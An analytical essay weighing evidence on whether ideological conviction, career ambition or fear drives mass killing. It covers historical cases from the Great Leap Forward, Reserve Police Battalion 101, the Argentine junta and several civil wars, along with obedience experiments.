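The strength of a belief still matters, because even a good rule protects people only if those in power care about it enough to keep it when they are frightened or find it inconvenient. The Bolsheviks abolished the death penalty at the front the day after they seized power, and within months they were shooting opponents. Robespierre similarly gave up his opposition to executions.

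Liberal states have dropped such restraints too. Britain and the United States killed hundreds of thousands of civilians by bombing German and Japanese cities. Sceptics can explain this without ideology, because cities were easier to hit than factories. A British study in 1941 had found that only one in three of the aircraft that reported attacking a target had come within five miles of it. Leader Maynard replies that the killing was out of all proportion to any military benefit and depended on ideas about warfare that were older than the war. He does not equate the bombing with the Holocaust, but the bombing shows that people who do not want to remake humanity can also accept the mass killing of civilians.

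### Could anyone recognise harmful content in advance?

The United Nations' guidance on preventing atrocities warns of ideologies that divide people into "us" and "them". Leader Maynard objects that such divisions are everywhere in politics. His six clusters are more specific, but Brown's case shows that they aren't enough on their own either. Brown thought slavery's supporters were dangerous and guilty of terrible crimes, and he was right about many of them. Many people who fight a justified war say similar things about the enemy. Anyone using the clusters therefore also has to check whether the supposed threat is real and whether the people in danger are the ones responsible for it.

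People often misjudge which doctrines of their own time are harmful. In the 1850s, white women who supported slavery wrote novels in reply to *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. *The Wrong Feeling of Feeling Right* describes how they portrayed abolitionism as a movement of excessive feeling, false facts and corrupted Christianity, and to their readers abolitionism was the harmful doctrine.

A movement's founding texts may also soon be out of date. Leader Maynard points out that people's values change slowly but their perceptions of the world can change fast, so a group can keep its humane principles and still decide within months that its neighbours are traitors. He thinks mass killing becomes a serious possibility when a crisis comes and hardliners already dominate.

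Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 out of 200 political movements will go on to commit mass killing, that all 5 use hardline language beforehand, and that a fifth of the other 195 use it too. A test for hardline language would flag 44 movements, 39 of which would never commit mass killing. The risk for a flagged movement would be about 11 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for movements in general. That is a good reason to watch those 44 movements more closely, but a government that treated them all as future killers would be wrong about nearly nine in ten.

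## Do ideologically committed leaders start more mass killing?

Those 200 movements are imaginary, but political scientists have compiled lists of real governments, including ones that committed no mass killing. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, began with 126 civil wars and collapses of government between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide followed in 35 of them. Politicide is the mass killing of people for their political opposition or their place in society, rather than their ethnicity or religion. Harff then looked for differences between those 35 crises and the other 91. Because the sample includes crises without mass killing, this is the kind of comparison Geddes wanted for economic growth.

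Harff found that mass killing was more likely to follow a crisis when the ruling elite held an exclusionary ideology. She called an ideology exclusionary if it held that some supreme goal or principle justified persecuting, eliminating or restricting the rights of particular kinds of people.

Harff's full model combined ideology with other risk factors. Hazlett (2011) re-examined it in *New Lessons Learned?* with more than ten years of new data and concluded that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. This doesn't refute the finding about ideology, because a factor can raise the risk of genocide on average and still be a poor guide to where the next one will happen. Harff's comparison also starts only once a crisis has begun, which is a bigger limitation for the question of true believers. If ideological leaders also cause more crises, the comparison will understate how much harm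 they do.

### Revolutionaries in office

*Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) avoided that problem by also including peaceful years. It covers 162 countries from 1955 to 2004 and records whether a genocide or politicide began in each country in each year.

Kim classified leaders as regular, irregular or revolutionary. Regular leaders took office by their country's established procedures. Irregular leaders seized power, for example in a coup, but did not try to remake society. Revolutionary leaders helped to overthrow the old order, by force or through mass protest, and their governments then made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, religion and official ideology. Only the first generation of leaders counts as revolutionary, so Lenin and Stalin would qualify but Khrushchev would not.

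| Leader's route to power | Share of country-years | Mass killings begun | Rate per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 70% | 16 | 0.3 |
| Irregular, not revolutionary | 17% | 8 | 0.8 |
| Revolutionary | 13% | 17 | 2.0 |

If the type of leader made no difference, revolutionaries would have begun about five of the 41 mass killings. They began 17, or 41 per cent. (The text of the article has 18, but its appendix lists 17, which matches the percentage it prints.)

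Poor countries at war might have both more revolutions and more massacres, so Kim adjusted for war, income, political instability, ethnic diversity and how democratic the country was. After these adjustments, the estimated risk of a mass killing beginning was 1.3 per cent a year under a revolutionary leader and 0.3 per cent under any other. An ongoing civil war raised the risk only slightly more than a revolutionary leader did, from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent. If the risk stayed constant, about 12 per cent of revolutionary leaders would begin a mass killing within ten years, compared with 3 per cent of other leaders.

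The irregular leaders are the closest group to cynics in these data, because someone who takes over a government by coup and leaves society much as it was probably wanted power more than change. After the adjustments, Kim found no clear evidence that these leaders were more dangerous than regular ones, and they were significantly less dangerous than revolutionaries. This counts against the idea that people who seize power for its own sake are the main source of mass killing. It is only weak evidence about careerists, who mostly serve governments rather than lead them.

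The revolutionaries' beliefs seem to have mattered a great deal. Kim's estimates imply that those with an exclusionary ideology, about half of the group, were roughly seven times as likely as regular leaders to begin a mass killing. The other half were a little under twice as likely, and their difference from regular leaders could easily be chance. The difference between the two halves was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Both halves had carried out revolutions, so this is some of the best statistical evidence that the content of a belief matters more than its strength. But it doesn't show that revolutionaries without such an ideology are safe, because the margin of error for them runs from about a third less risk than a regular leader to five times as much.

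### What revolution measures besides belief

The chaos that follows a revolution may lead to massacres whoever is in charge, but the timing of the killings suggests that this explains at most part of these results. The risk was high just after a revolution, fell, and then rose again once the leader had been in office for about six years. Nine of the 17 mass killings began when the leader had been in power for ten to twenty years. Kim suggests that ageing revolutionaries may be disappointed by how little society has changed and try to revive the revolution, as Mao did in the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s.

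However, leaders may have carried out the late killings because they had the power to, rather than because they still believed. About 40 per cent of revolutionary leaders lost office within five years, and those who lasted longer probably had the most obedient parties and police.

Leaders who take power through revolution tend to have strong convictions, but they also tend to tolerate enormous risks, since most attempts to overthrow a government fail. They have often learned that violence works, and they tend to have a disciplined organisation that has fought beside them and will follow orders that an ordinary army might refuse. Any of these other factors could make mass killing more likely even if ideology had no effect, and Kim writes that the study can't measure how much each contributes.

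Comparing revolutionaries with and without exclusionary ideologies removes only some of this confusion. Leaders of violent revolutions also appeared more dangerous than leaders of peaceful ones, although that difference could be due to chance. Because Kim tested ideology and violence separately, some of the apparent effect of an exclusionary ideology may come from having fought a war.

The measure also misclassifies some people. Kim cites Idi Amin's murders in Uganda as an example of killing after a revolution, but Amin was an army commander who took power in a coup, and few people would call him a true believer. A sincere revolutionary who took power and then compromised might not count, because the definition depends on what the government did.

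Judging which ideologies are exclusionary raises a similar problem. Kim's measure came from Harff and her colleagues Ted Gurr and Monty Marshall, who also compiled the list of mass killings. They had written criteria, but it is hard to judge how extreme a government's doctrine is without being influenced by how many people it killed. The political scientist Eelco van der Maat (2020), in *Genocidal Consolidation*, asks whether communist leaders who avoided mass violence were really less radical, or whether scholars call them less radical because they killed fewer people.

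Seventeen cases is also a small number, but the main result is fairly robust. Even if five of them had begun under other kinds of leader, revolutionaries' unadjusted rate would still be almost three times everyone else's. Kim also tried 2,048 combinations of control variables, and the effect remained significant in all of them. The results by ideology and by years in office are less reliable, because splitting 17 cases leaves only a few in each group. The controls also can't adjust for something nobody measured, such as a leader's appetite for risk.

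### Counting the dead since 1800

Kim's method gives every mass killing equal weight, so one that killed a few thousand people counts as much as the Khmer Rouge's. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts deaths instead. The essay lists 116 events and classifies who was responsible for those with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 95 per cent of all the deaths on the list. It attributes 174 million deaths, or 69 per cent, to fanatical actors and 40 million, or 16 per cent, to non-fanatical ones. About 15 per cent are in neither group.

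These percentages are less exact than they look. Leader Maynard gives a range of 80 million to 200 million deaths in mass killings since 1900 alone. The essay's classifications were made by people who say they aren't historians and remain unsure about many of them.

Famines show how much the rules for inclusion matter. The essay includes the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33, on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse. It leaves out the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million people, because Mao's government apparently did not intend to starve them. It also leaves out famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million, where colonial rule and a belief in leaving markets alone made droughts deadlier. It omits the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people, mainly because of their dates.

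The table shows how adding these deaths back changes the published shares. It treats the Great Leap Forward as fanatical, and the Indian famines (27.5 million deaths) and slave trades as non-fanatical.

| Deaths included | Fanatical | Non-fanatical |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 69% | 16% |
| Adding the Great Leap Forward | 72% | 14% |
| Adding the Indian famines | 62% | 24% |
| Adding both sets of famines | 66% | 22% |
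| Adding both sets of famines and the slave trades | 60% | 29% |

The last row is unfair to the essay in one respect, because an earlier starting date would also bring in wars of religion. Still, fanatics are responsible for most of the deaths in every row. Together, the exclusions roughly halve the share of deaths attributed to non-fanatical killers.

Who counts as a fanatic could matter more. The essay treats the First World War as mainly geopolitical competition, although it grants that fervent nationalism helped cause the war. One could just as reasonably classify some of the governments that fought it as fanatical. Conversely, one could attribute more of the deaths under Stalin or Mao to their struggles for power.

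A debate about the essay shows how hard this is. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its civilian allies, encouraged by the United States, killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, most of them suspected communists. A reader from Indonesia cited this as evidence that people who see themselves as rational defenders of freedom can also support mass murder. The authors agreed that the United States bore much of the blame but attributed the killing largely to fanatical anti-communism, which divided the world into good and evil and justified any means. They argued that liberal democracies had betrayed their own principles. Other readers replied that communists make the same excuse for Stalin.

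Reclassifying Indonesia would barely change the totals, since a million deaths is less than half a per cent of them, but the reasoning matters more. In the essay's defence, Harff's list of exclusionary ideologies also includes rigid anti-communism. But if supporting a massacre out of fear of an evil enemy makes a government fanatical, a great many governments at war will qualify. What leaders said before they took power is better evidence, and the essay cites it for a few of them. Hitler set out his racial doctrine in *Mein Kampf* eight years before becoming chancellor, and in 1906 Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination".

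The essay's figures also suggest that fanaticism was most deadly when combined with total control of a state. Almost 80 per cent of the deaths attributed to fanatics, 138 million, occurred under totalitarian regimes. Outside those regimes, fanatical actors killed about 36 million people, slightly fewer than the 40 million killed by all non-fanatical actors. This could mean that total power is the real danger. The essay argues that fanatics build totalitarian states because they can't carry out their plans without them. That is plausible for Lenin and Hitler, but someone who inherits such a state may kill for other reasons.

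Motives can also combine. Eswaran (2021), in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, assumes that attackers want territory and adds the effect of dividing people into "us" and "them". In data for 1800 to 2020, religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity.

### Killing to defeat rivals

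Van der Maat explains the Indonesian massacres, and many others, without relying on anyone's convictions. In his theory, a dictator has powerful rivals inside his own government. He can't arrest them, because they command troops and might overthrow him first. So he arms militias that his rivals don't control and sets them on an ethnic group or a class. Local officials then have to help, resist or look away, which shows him whose side they are on. He can replace or kill the ones who resist. Once his rivals have lost their supporters in the provinces, he can purge them safely.

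Rwanda in 1994 is the clearest example. Hutu hardliners were competing with Hutu reformers when the president was assassinated. When militias began killing Tutsi civilians, officials in areas where the reformers were strong organised the most resistance. The hardliners sent in militias from neighbouring districts, and within two weeks they had killed, driven out or won over most of these officials.

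To test the theory, van der Maat collected data on non-democratic countries from 1950 to 2004. He set aside 19 campaigns in which governments had killed civilians to deprive guerrillas of support. That left 12 episodes with at least 10,000 deaths a year. Six of the 12 began soon after a coup, an attempted coup or a rumour of one, although such events occurred in only 11 per cent of country-years. Governments purged powerful insiders in half of the years with this kind of violence, compared with 13 per cent of other years.

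Van der Maat argues that ideology can't easily explain this timing. A leader devoted to a vision of society should secure his position first and start killing later, when it is less risky. A zealot who ignored the risk should lose power more often, but the leaders who began these killings were less likely than similar leaders to die violently or go to prison in the next five years.

That last comparison rests on only ten leaders, and it leaves out anyone who tried the strategy but lost power before the killing reached the threshold. A true believer also doesn't have to be reckless, since someone convinced that his rivals will betray the revolution has an ideological reason to destroy them at once. Kim and van der Maat use the Cultural Revolution to support different explanations, though both could be true. Kim sees a disappointed revolutionary trying to revive his cause, while van der Maat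 includes the event among the struggles for power, because Mao was in open conflict with his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, and faced an alleged coup plot.

Rivalry also leaves much unexplained. Van der Maat's data contain 292 country-years with a coup or talk of one, and this kind of mass killing followed in only six. Belief may help explain which threatened dictators turned to massacre, and against whom. Mao began three of the 12 episodes and Pol Pot one, and both were revolutionaries with exclusionary doctrines. Van der Maat describes his theory as agnostic about ideology, and thinks ideology might provide targets or limit the options a leader considers.

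His theory doesn't require the killers to be believers either. He argues that leaders can recruit militias from poor, unemployed and low-status people, who gain loot and status from the violence. In Rwanda, once the killing had started, some homeless people joined in for the loot.

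## Believers and careerists among those who carried out the violence

Kim and van der Maat studied rulers, but a ruler who wants to seize a harvest or kill a minority needs thousands of people to do it. Some of them share his convictions, while others want promotion or are afraid. The best way to separate these motives is to compare subordinates who had much the same orders and see who went furthest.

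### Promotion and grain in China's Great Leap Forward

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to raise China's output extremely quickly. Local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, and the state raised its grain quotas to match. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that the state took 40 per cent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although output had fallen by 13 per cent. In the famine that followed, death rates changed only modestly in provinces such as Shanxi and Jiangxi, but rose by about 30 per 1,000 people in Anhui and Sichuan. Mao's beliefs can't explain that difference, because he ruled all four provinces.

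Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, looked for the explanation in officials' careers. They compared provincial leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with those who were alternates. An alternate who became a full member gained far more privilege, status and power. Full members could rise further only by entering the Politburo, which was very hard, so alternates had more to gain by impressing Mao.

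Kung and Chen found that excess grain procurement was about 3 per cent higher in provinces run by an alternate. They linked this to roughly 1.11 extra deaths per 1,000 people, or about 33,000 in a province of 30 million. They wrote that political rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate, and presented career incentives as a better explanation than ideology or the leaders' personal quirks.

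These figures are no longer safe to rely on. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that the article may contain errors "that make the core findings unreliable". They mentioned inaccurate descriptions of some statistical models, and indicators that Kung and Chen may have compiled or calculated incorrectly. Kung and Chen told the journal that the original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis on them.

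The editors refer readers to a 2014 critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao, who put a question mark after the original title and added political loyalty to the subtitle. Loyalty is an obvious alternative to career ambition as an explanation. An official who seized too much grain because he believed in the Leap would look the same in procurement statistics as one who did it for promotion.

Kung (2014) had meanwhile tried a stricter test in *The Emperor Strikes Back*. This was a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The lowest-ranked full members and the highest-ranked alternates should have been similar in most respects, but the alternates had more to gain from promotion. Near the cut-off, Kung found a gap in grain procurement three times as large as the average gap between all alternates and all full members. If the data are sound,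 that is better evidence for ambition than the original comparison. But China had fewer than 30 provinces, so only a handful of leaders can have been close to the cut-off, and one unusually zealous governor could have changed the result.

Kung also suggests that Mao promoted a few radical, lower-ranked full members shortly before the Leap to show other full members, who had little reason to exert themselves, that zeal could earn them promotion. If that is right, ambitious officials had to behave like believers because a believer was choosing whom to promote.

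### Fear after a purge

There is better evidence that fear made officials seize grain. In 1957 Mao invited open criticism of the party, then turned on the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. By the time the campaign ended in 1958, the party had labelled nearly half a million people "rightists". They lost their jobs, and the authorities sent many to labour camps. Objecting to the government's grain policy was one of the main grounds for the label. In 83 counties with suitable records, officials made up an average of 60 per cent of the victims.

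He and Wu collected the number of victims in 1,389 counties from local histories, which averaged 180 per county. They asked whether the officials who survived a heavier purge took more grain during the Leap. They counted a county as over-extracting if it kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person for the year, an amount barely enough to prevent hunger.

By their estimates, going from a lightly purged county (55 victims) to a heavily purged one (226) raised the chance of over-extraction by 11 percentage points and the death rate in a famine year from about 26 to 28 per 1,000. The *People's Daily* was also somewhat more likely to report implausibly high crop yields from counties with more victims, although that result is statistically weaker.

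A zealous county leader might have run both a harsh purge and a harsh grain collection, in which case the purge itself would have had no effect. To test this, He and Wu looked separately at counties where a new party secretary had taken over after the purge, and the link remained. Counties that had suffered more in earlier campaigns against other groups did not have higher death rates during the Leap.

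They also compared counties on either side of the line around the territory the Communists held before 1949, whose position was an accident of the civil war of the 1940s. Counties just outside the line later had about twice as many purge victims as those just inside it, and their death rates in 1960 were about a fifth higher. Officials outside the line had left villagers more grain before the purge, and left them less soon afterwards. Lenient officials had turned harsh within a couple of years, which looks more like fear than a mass change of belief.

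The party might instead have replaced doubters with believers. A study by He and Wu found no rise in the turnover of county party secretaries after a heavier purge, and the victims amounted to less than 8 per cent of party membership in the average county. But they say they can't tell from their data how much of the effect came from fear and how much from new personnel. Counties that came under Communist rule later may also have differed in ways nobody recorded, such as how secure their officials felt.

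Average death rates had been 10 to 13 per 1,000 before the Leap and reached 28 in 1960, so the estimated gap of about two deaths per 1,000 between lightly and heavily purged counties is a small part of the rise. But a comparison between counties would miss the effect of any fear that officials felt everywhere.

A frightened official is neither a true believer nor, in the usual sense, a careerist. He may only want to stay out of a camp. But to look loyal he has to guess what the ruler believes, and Mao's purge had made his beliefs very clear.

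### Ordinary men or real Nazis?

The Chinese studies infer motives from statistics, but for Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, historians have the testimony of 210 former members whom prosecutors questioned after the war. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) uses it to reconstruct the unit's first massacre. Early on 13 July 1942 the commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered his men outside a Polish village. With tears in his eyes, he told them they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people there. He said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. One man did, and after Trapp silenced an officer who began to berate the man, ten or twelve others followed. Some policemen asked to stop later, or slipped away. By dusk the rest had shot about 1,500 people.

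According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?*, the battalion eventually killed 38,000 Jews and deported 45,000 to the death camp at Treblinka. In *Ordinary Men* (2024), an excerpt from a book first published in 1992, Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers.

Most of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 were unlikely fanatics. They were working-class men from Hamburg, 39 years old on average, who had grown up before the Nazis came to power. The historian Christopher Browning found that the battalion's indoctrination material was dull, and that the pamphlets on race ended by urging readers to have more children rather than to kill. Fear of punishment is also a poor explanation, because the battalion's commander, Wilhelm Trapp, protected men who refused. In decades of trials, no defendant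 had been able to document a case of someone being severely punished for refusing to shoot civilians. Browning gives most weight to conformity, including the policemen's wish not to look weak in front of their comrades.

Careers mattered as well, and the evidence comes mainly from the men who refused. Lieutenant Buchmann, who owned a family lumber business, and Gustav Michaelson both said they had civilian careers to return to, so they did not need to worry about their prospects in the police. Captain Hoffmann, who did worry about his career, hid his stomach cramps from his superiors so that he could keep his command. Browning thinks the killings at least partly caused the cramps. None of the admitted shooters gave his career as a reason.

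The sociologist Michael Mann, who studied the biographies of 1,581 people involved in Nazi genocide, thought historians had underestimated conviction. According to Times Higher Education's *Bitter ideology united killers* (2001), about two-thirds of them could loosely count as "real Nazis" before the war, and just over a third also had a record of violence or fanaticism. Many came from territories Germany had lost after the First World War, or from nearby districts. Mann suspected that bitterness about those losses had drawn them towards Nazism.

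He also re-examined Battalion 101. The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?* reports his finding that 38 per cent of the policemen belonged to the Nazi Party, about twice the rate among German men, and that 10 of the 13 convicted of war crimes were members. For a battalion of 500, those figures give the following conviction rates.

| | Party members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Policemen | 190 | 310 |
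| Convicted | 10 | 3 |
| Conviction rate | 5.3% | 1.0% |

So party members were about five times as likely to be convicted. They may have killed more eagerly, but they were also more likely to hold rank, and prosecutors tend to pursue the people who gave orders. Browning found that 22 of the 32 non-commissioned officers he could trace were party members, compared with 25 per cent of the ordinary policemen. Rank may also explain part of the gap between Browning's 25 per cent and Mann's 38 per cent, because Browning's figure leaves out the officers and sergeants.

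Mann's larger sample has the same weakness. Prosecutors found it easier to identify a notorious SS man than an anonymous reservist, so committed Nazis are probably over-represented. A sample of perpetrators also can't show how dangerous Nazi belief was, because it leaves out the millions of party members who killed nobody.

Browning's evidence, by contrast, probably understates the role of ideology because it relies on defendants' testimony. Mann (2012), in *Nazis, II*, points out that defendants had every reason to say they were frightened or obeying orders, and none to admit that they hated Jews. The policemen's conduct is harder to dismiss than their testimony. Most kept shooting after their commander had told them they did not have to, although conformity could explain that too.

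Party membership is only a rough guide to belief. Trapp had joined in December 1932, before Hitler took power, yet he wept over the order and complained about it all day. He also said that orders were orders. Mann did not think his subjects had been killers from the start, and told Times Higher Education that "the vast majority never dreamt they'd be killing in large numbers". In his account, committed and experienced Nazis guided newer recruits into murder. Browning's figures on the battalion's sergeants fit that account well, so the two scholars disagree less about how the battalion worked than the titles of their works suggest.

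### Believers and underachievers in the Argentine army

The Argentine dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 allows a closer comparison, because researchers know much about officers who did not take part in the worst of the violence. The generals who overthrew President Isabel Perón in March 1976 believed that left-wing guerrillas were only the visible part of an enemy hidden throughout society, and they told the army to destroy that enemy. Soldiers and intelligence agents kidnapped, tortured and killed thousands of people.

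The officers who received these instructions did not all share the generals' outlook. Scharpf (2018), in *Ideology and state terror*, identified the beliefs of military commanders and compared the violence they carried out. Nationalist officers from the infantry, artillery and communications branches committed significantly more violence than liberal officers from the cavalry, who rejected the terror programme. Because the army's leaders wanted terror across the country, this difference is good evidence that conviction affects how far subordinates go.

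But the branches differed in social class as well as belief. Cavalry officers usually came from influential upper-class military families, while many infantry officers had modest origins. A man with money and connections risks less by displeasing his superiors, and Buchmann's lumber business gave him that security. Some of the conduct that looks like liberal conscience may instead reflect a secure social position.

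Ambition played a clearer role in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit at the centre of the disappearances. Officers could ask to serve there, and most stayed for a few years before returning to the regular army. Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* compares the 152 members who had graduated from the army's academy with the rest of the 4,287 officers from the classes of 1947 to 1975. The army forced officers to retire if they were passed over for promotion too often, and those who had done badly at the academy rarely reached the top. Secret police work was unpleasant enough to put off officers with better prospects, so it gave weaker ones a chance to stand out.

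Scharpf and Gläßel estimated that an otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5 per cent chance of serving in the battalion if he graduated top of his class and a 9 per cent chance if he graduated bottom. Serving there helped officers' careers. Members stayed in the army an average of 16 months longer than officers with similar academy results, and retired at higher ranks. Among new members, low performers were also more likely to go to the department that carried out the kidnappings.

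This is strong evidence that blocked careers led some officers to join the secret police, but it doesn't show that career worries mattered more than belief. Infantry officers and officers who had trained under earlier military governments were more likely to join, and both patterns could reflect ideology. Scharpf and Gläßel had each man's class rank but only indirect evidence of his beliefs, so they could measure ambition much more precisely than conviction. Even among the lowest-ranked graduates, more than nine in ten never joined.

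The two Argentine studies are compatible because they concern different decisions. Conviction seems to have influenced how much violence a commander carried out in his area, and a poor record influenced who applied for work that most officers avoided.

### Rebels who join for pay and rebels who join for a cause

Weinstein (2006), in *Violence*, a chapter of the book *Inside Rebellion*, argues that what a rebel group can offer recruits affects how its members treat civilians. A group with diamonds, drugs or a rich foreign backer can pay recruits at once, so it attracts people who want quick rewards. A poor group, as new ones often are, can only promise a better future, so most of its recruits believe in the cause. Weinstein calls such groups activist rebellions.

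The difference grows once the fighting starts. Commanders of a well-funded group struggle to stop their men from looting, because loot is part of why they joined. Villagers respond by hiding food or helping the army, and the rebels punish whole villages because they can't tell who betrayed them. Activists are easier to discipline, and villagers who trust them will tell them who the informers are. Weinstein therefore expects activist groups to choose their victims more carefully and use much less violence.

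Sierra Leone's civil war, which began in 1991, fits the argument fairly well. The Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel group with Liberian backing and access to diamonds, became notorious for cutting off people's hands. According to Tufts University's *Sierra Leone*, the RUF was responsible for most of the killings and the largest share of other abuses.

Humphreys and Weinstein (2004) surveyed a representative sample of 1,043 former combatants from the war's various factions. Their later analysis, *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War* (2006), found the most abuse in units that recruited with material rewards, had no effective way to punish indiscipline and were ethnically mixed. A unit's ties to the local community seemed to matter much less. These are associations, and a commander who didn't care about civilians might have both recruited with loot and left looters unpunished.

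A bigger problem with treating the RUF as a test of greed is that almost nine in ten of its fighters in the survey said it had abducted them. Someone kidnapped as a teenager is neither a believer nor a careerist. The RUF shows what can happen when a group has few committed members, but not that it went wrong because it attracted greedy people.

Commanders can also try to produce commitment after people join. In *The commander's dilemma*, Hoover Green (2016) says the leaders of every armed group need fighters who will kill without hesitation but won't kill, rape or steal whenever they feel like it. Rewards and punishments alone can't achieve both. She thinks the most promising remedy is political education, which teaches fighters what the war is for and so brings their wishes closer to their commanders'. In an interview (Drexel University, *The Commander's Dilemma*, 2019), she says the lessons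 have to be detailed, not "something vague like 'yay democracy.'"

Hoover Green's prediction is narrower than Weinstein's. She expects well-taught fighters to use fewer kinds of violence, but not necessarily to kill fewer people. A group might shoot many suspected informers but hardly ever rape or loot. She found preliminary support in data on reported rape by rebel forces in many countries, and in a closer study of the civil war in El Salvador.

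El Salvador's civil war, from 1980 to 1992, set the FMLN, a left-wing guerrilla coalition, against a US-backed government. The FMLN put great effort into political education. A United Nations truth commission later received thousands of complaints of serious abuses. About 85 per cent were against the state's forces and their allies, and only about 5 per cent were against the guerrillas.

Political education can't explain the whole gap between the guerrillas' and the army's violence against civilians. The guerrillas depended on peasants for food and information, while the army treated many of the same peasants as the enemy. Much of the army's killing was also policy. At El Mozote in December 1981, an elite battalion murdered hundreds of villagers, many of them children, in an organised operation that lasted for days. Teaching the soldiers more of the government's anti-communism probably would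 not have prevented the massacre.

### Shining Path and Islamic State

Peru's Shining Path was very violent, though by Weinstein's argument it should have been restrained. Abimael Guzmán, a philosophy professor, built the movement during the 1970s among students and teachers in one of the country's poorest regions. It had no money and demanded years of study and obedience. Peru's truth commission estimated that about 69,000 people died in the conflict between 1980 and 2000, and held Shining Path responsible for 54 per cent of the deaths that witnesses reported to it.

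Shining Path's leaders planned some of its worst killings. In April 1983, after peasants around Lucanamarca turned against the movement and killed a local commander, its fighters murdered 69 people there, including young children. Guzmán said in 1988 that the central leadership had decided on the attack to teach the peasants a lesson, so a lack of discipline can't explain the massacre.

Weinstein, who studied Shining Path, can fairly reply that it often chose its victims individually, for example by executing village mayors after a mock trial. He also found that its branch in the Upper Huallaga valley, which funded itself through the coca trade, was more prone to indiscriminate abuse than the main organisation. That supports his point about money. But choosing victims carefully does not limit the number of deaths if the doctrine holds that many people deserve to die.

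Hoover Green's prediction fits the evidence better. The commission attributed about 83 per cent of the rapes it recorded to the state's forces and about 11 per cent to the rebel groups. Shining Path killed more people than the army did, but apparently used rape much less. But in the jungle, Shining Path held thousands of indigenous Asháninka people in camps and forced some of the women into sexual relationships.

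Islamic State is a harder case for both theories. It paid its fighters and was rich by 2014, when it controlled oil wells and the city of Mosul. It also attracted many thousands of foreigners, some of whom had left comfortable lives and volunteered to die. On a few thousand leaked entry forms, about 70 per cent of recruits were recorded as having only a basic knowledge of Islamic law. The group gave recruits religious instruction before they fought, much as Hoover Green would recommend, but they went on to use almost every kind of violence.

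In August 2014 Islamic State attacked the Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq. Researchers who later surveyed displaced families estimated that the group killed about 3,100 people and kidnapped about 6,800. Its fighters forced many of the women and girls into sexual slavery. This was the group's policy. It defended slavery as a religious duty in its magazine, and its officials issued rules on buying, selling and raping captives.

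Hoover Green's theory still holds in a modified form. Political education brings fighters' conduct closer to what their commanders want, so it restrains them only when the commanders want restraint. The FMLN and Islamic State both taught their members what the war was for, but only Islamic State taught them that they could own their captives. The content of the lessons seems to matter more than how thoroughly fighters learned them.

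### Who sets a policy and who executes it

Most of these studies compare people or places under the same policy, such as Chinese counties during the Great Leap or Argentine officers under the junta. These comparisons can show which subordinates went furthest, but not why leaders gave the orders. Evidence that ambition or fear drove officials to seize grain therefore does not show that careerists would have started the Leap, and Kim's results on revolutionary leaders suggest that belief matters more in the decision to start such a policy.

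This suggests a rough division of labour, in line with Stangneth's distinction between engineers and cogs. Committed people, such as the sergeants of Battalion 101, stood between the leaders who set a policy and the reservists who carried it out, and turned orders into routine. Mann's sample probably includes many of these committed people, while Browning's battalion consisted mostly of the men below them.

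A movement may need believers mainly to win power. Once it controls a state, it can offer officers a longer career, as the Argentine junta did, or threaten officials with a labour camp, as Mao did.

The people who carry out a policy can also make it worse. According to He and Wu, Chinese officials who invented record harvests helped Mao silence colleagues who doubted the Great Leap Forward. During Stalin's terror, local officials competed to raise their quotas for arrests and executions, largely because they feared for their own lives. Neither Mao nor Stalin had to persuade such people that the policy was right. A sincere leader with frightened subordinates may be more dangerous than one surrounded by believers, because some believers might argue with him about what the cause requires.

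The few who held back usually had something else to rely on. Argentina's cavalry officers had different convictions as well as better connections, and Buchmann and Michaelson had civilian careers. Buchmann told his superiors the night before the massacre that he could not take part in shooting defenceless women and children, so they had him escort the Jewish men the battalion had selected for forced labour.

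## Experiments on whether a good cause loosens scruples

Psychologists can vary the reason they give people for doing something unpleasant and count how many carry on, which historians can't do with an event like the Jozefow massacre. Much of this work reinterprets the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. An experimenter then told them to give another man an electric shock each time he made a mistake, increasing the voltage in 30 steps to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts.

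Money is a poor explanation, since Milgram told the volunteers they could keep their few dollars whatever happened. He thought that people facing an authority stop feeling responsible for what they do. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher propose instead that the volunteers carried on because they identified with science and trusted the experimenter as its representative. They call this engaged followership. In Milgram's account, the volunteers resemble the thoughtless official Arendt saw in Eichmann, while in Haslam and Reicher's they are closer to believers, who find the work unpleasant but think it worthwhile.

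Obedience fell when the study looked less scientific. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports that 48 per cent of volunteers went to the end when Milgram moved from Yale to commercial premises in Bridgeport, and 20 per cent when the man in charge had no academic affiliation. With 40 people in each version, the drop from 65 per cent at Yale to 48 per cent could easily be chance. The drop to 20 per cent is too large for that, but Milgram would also have expected people to disobey a man with no authority.

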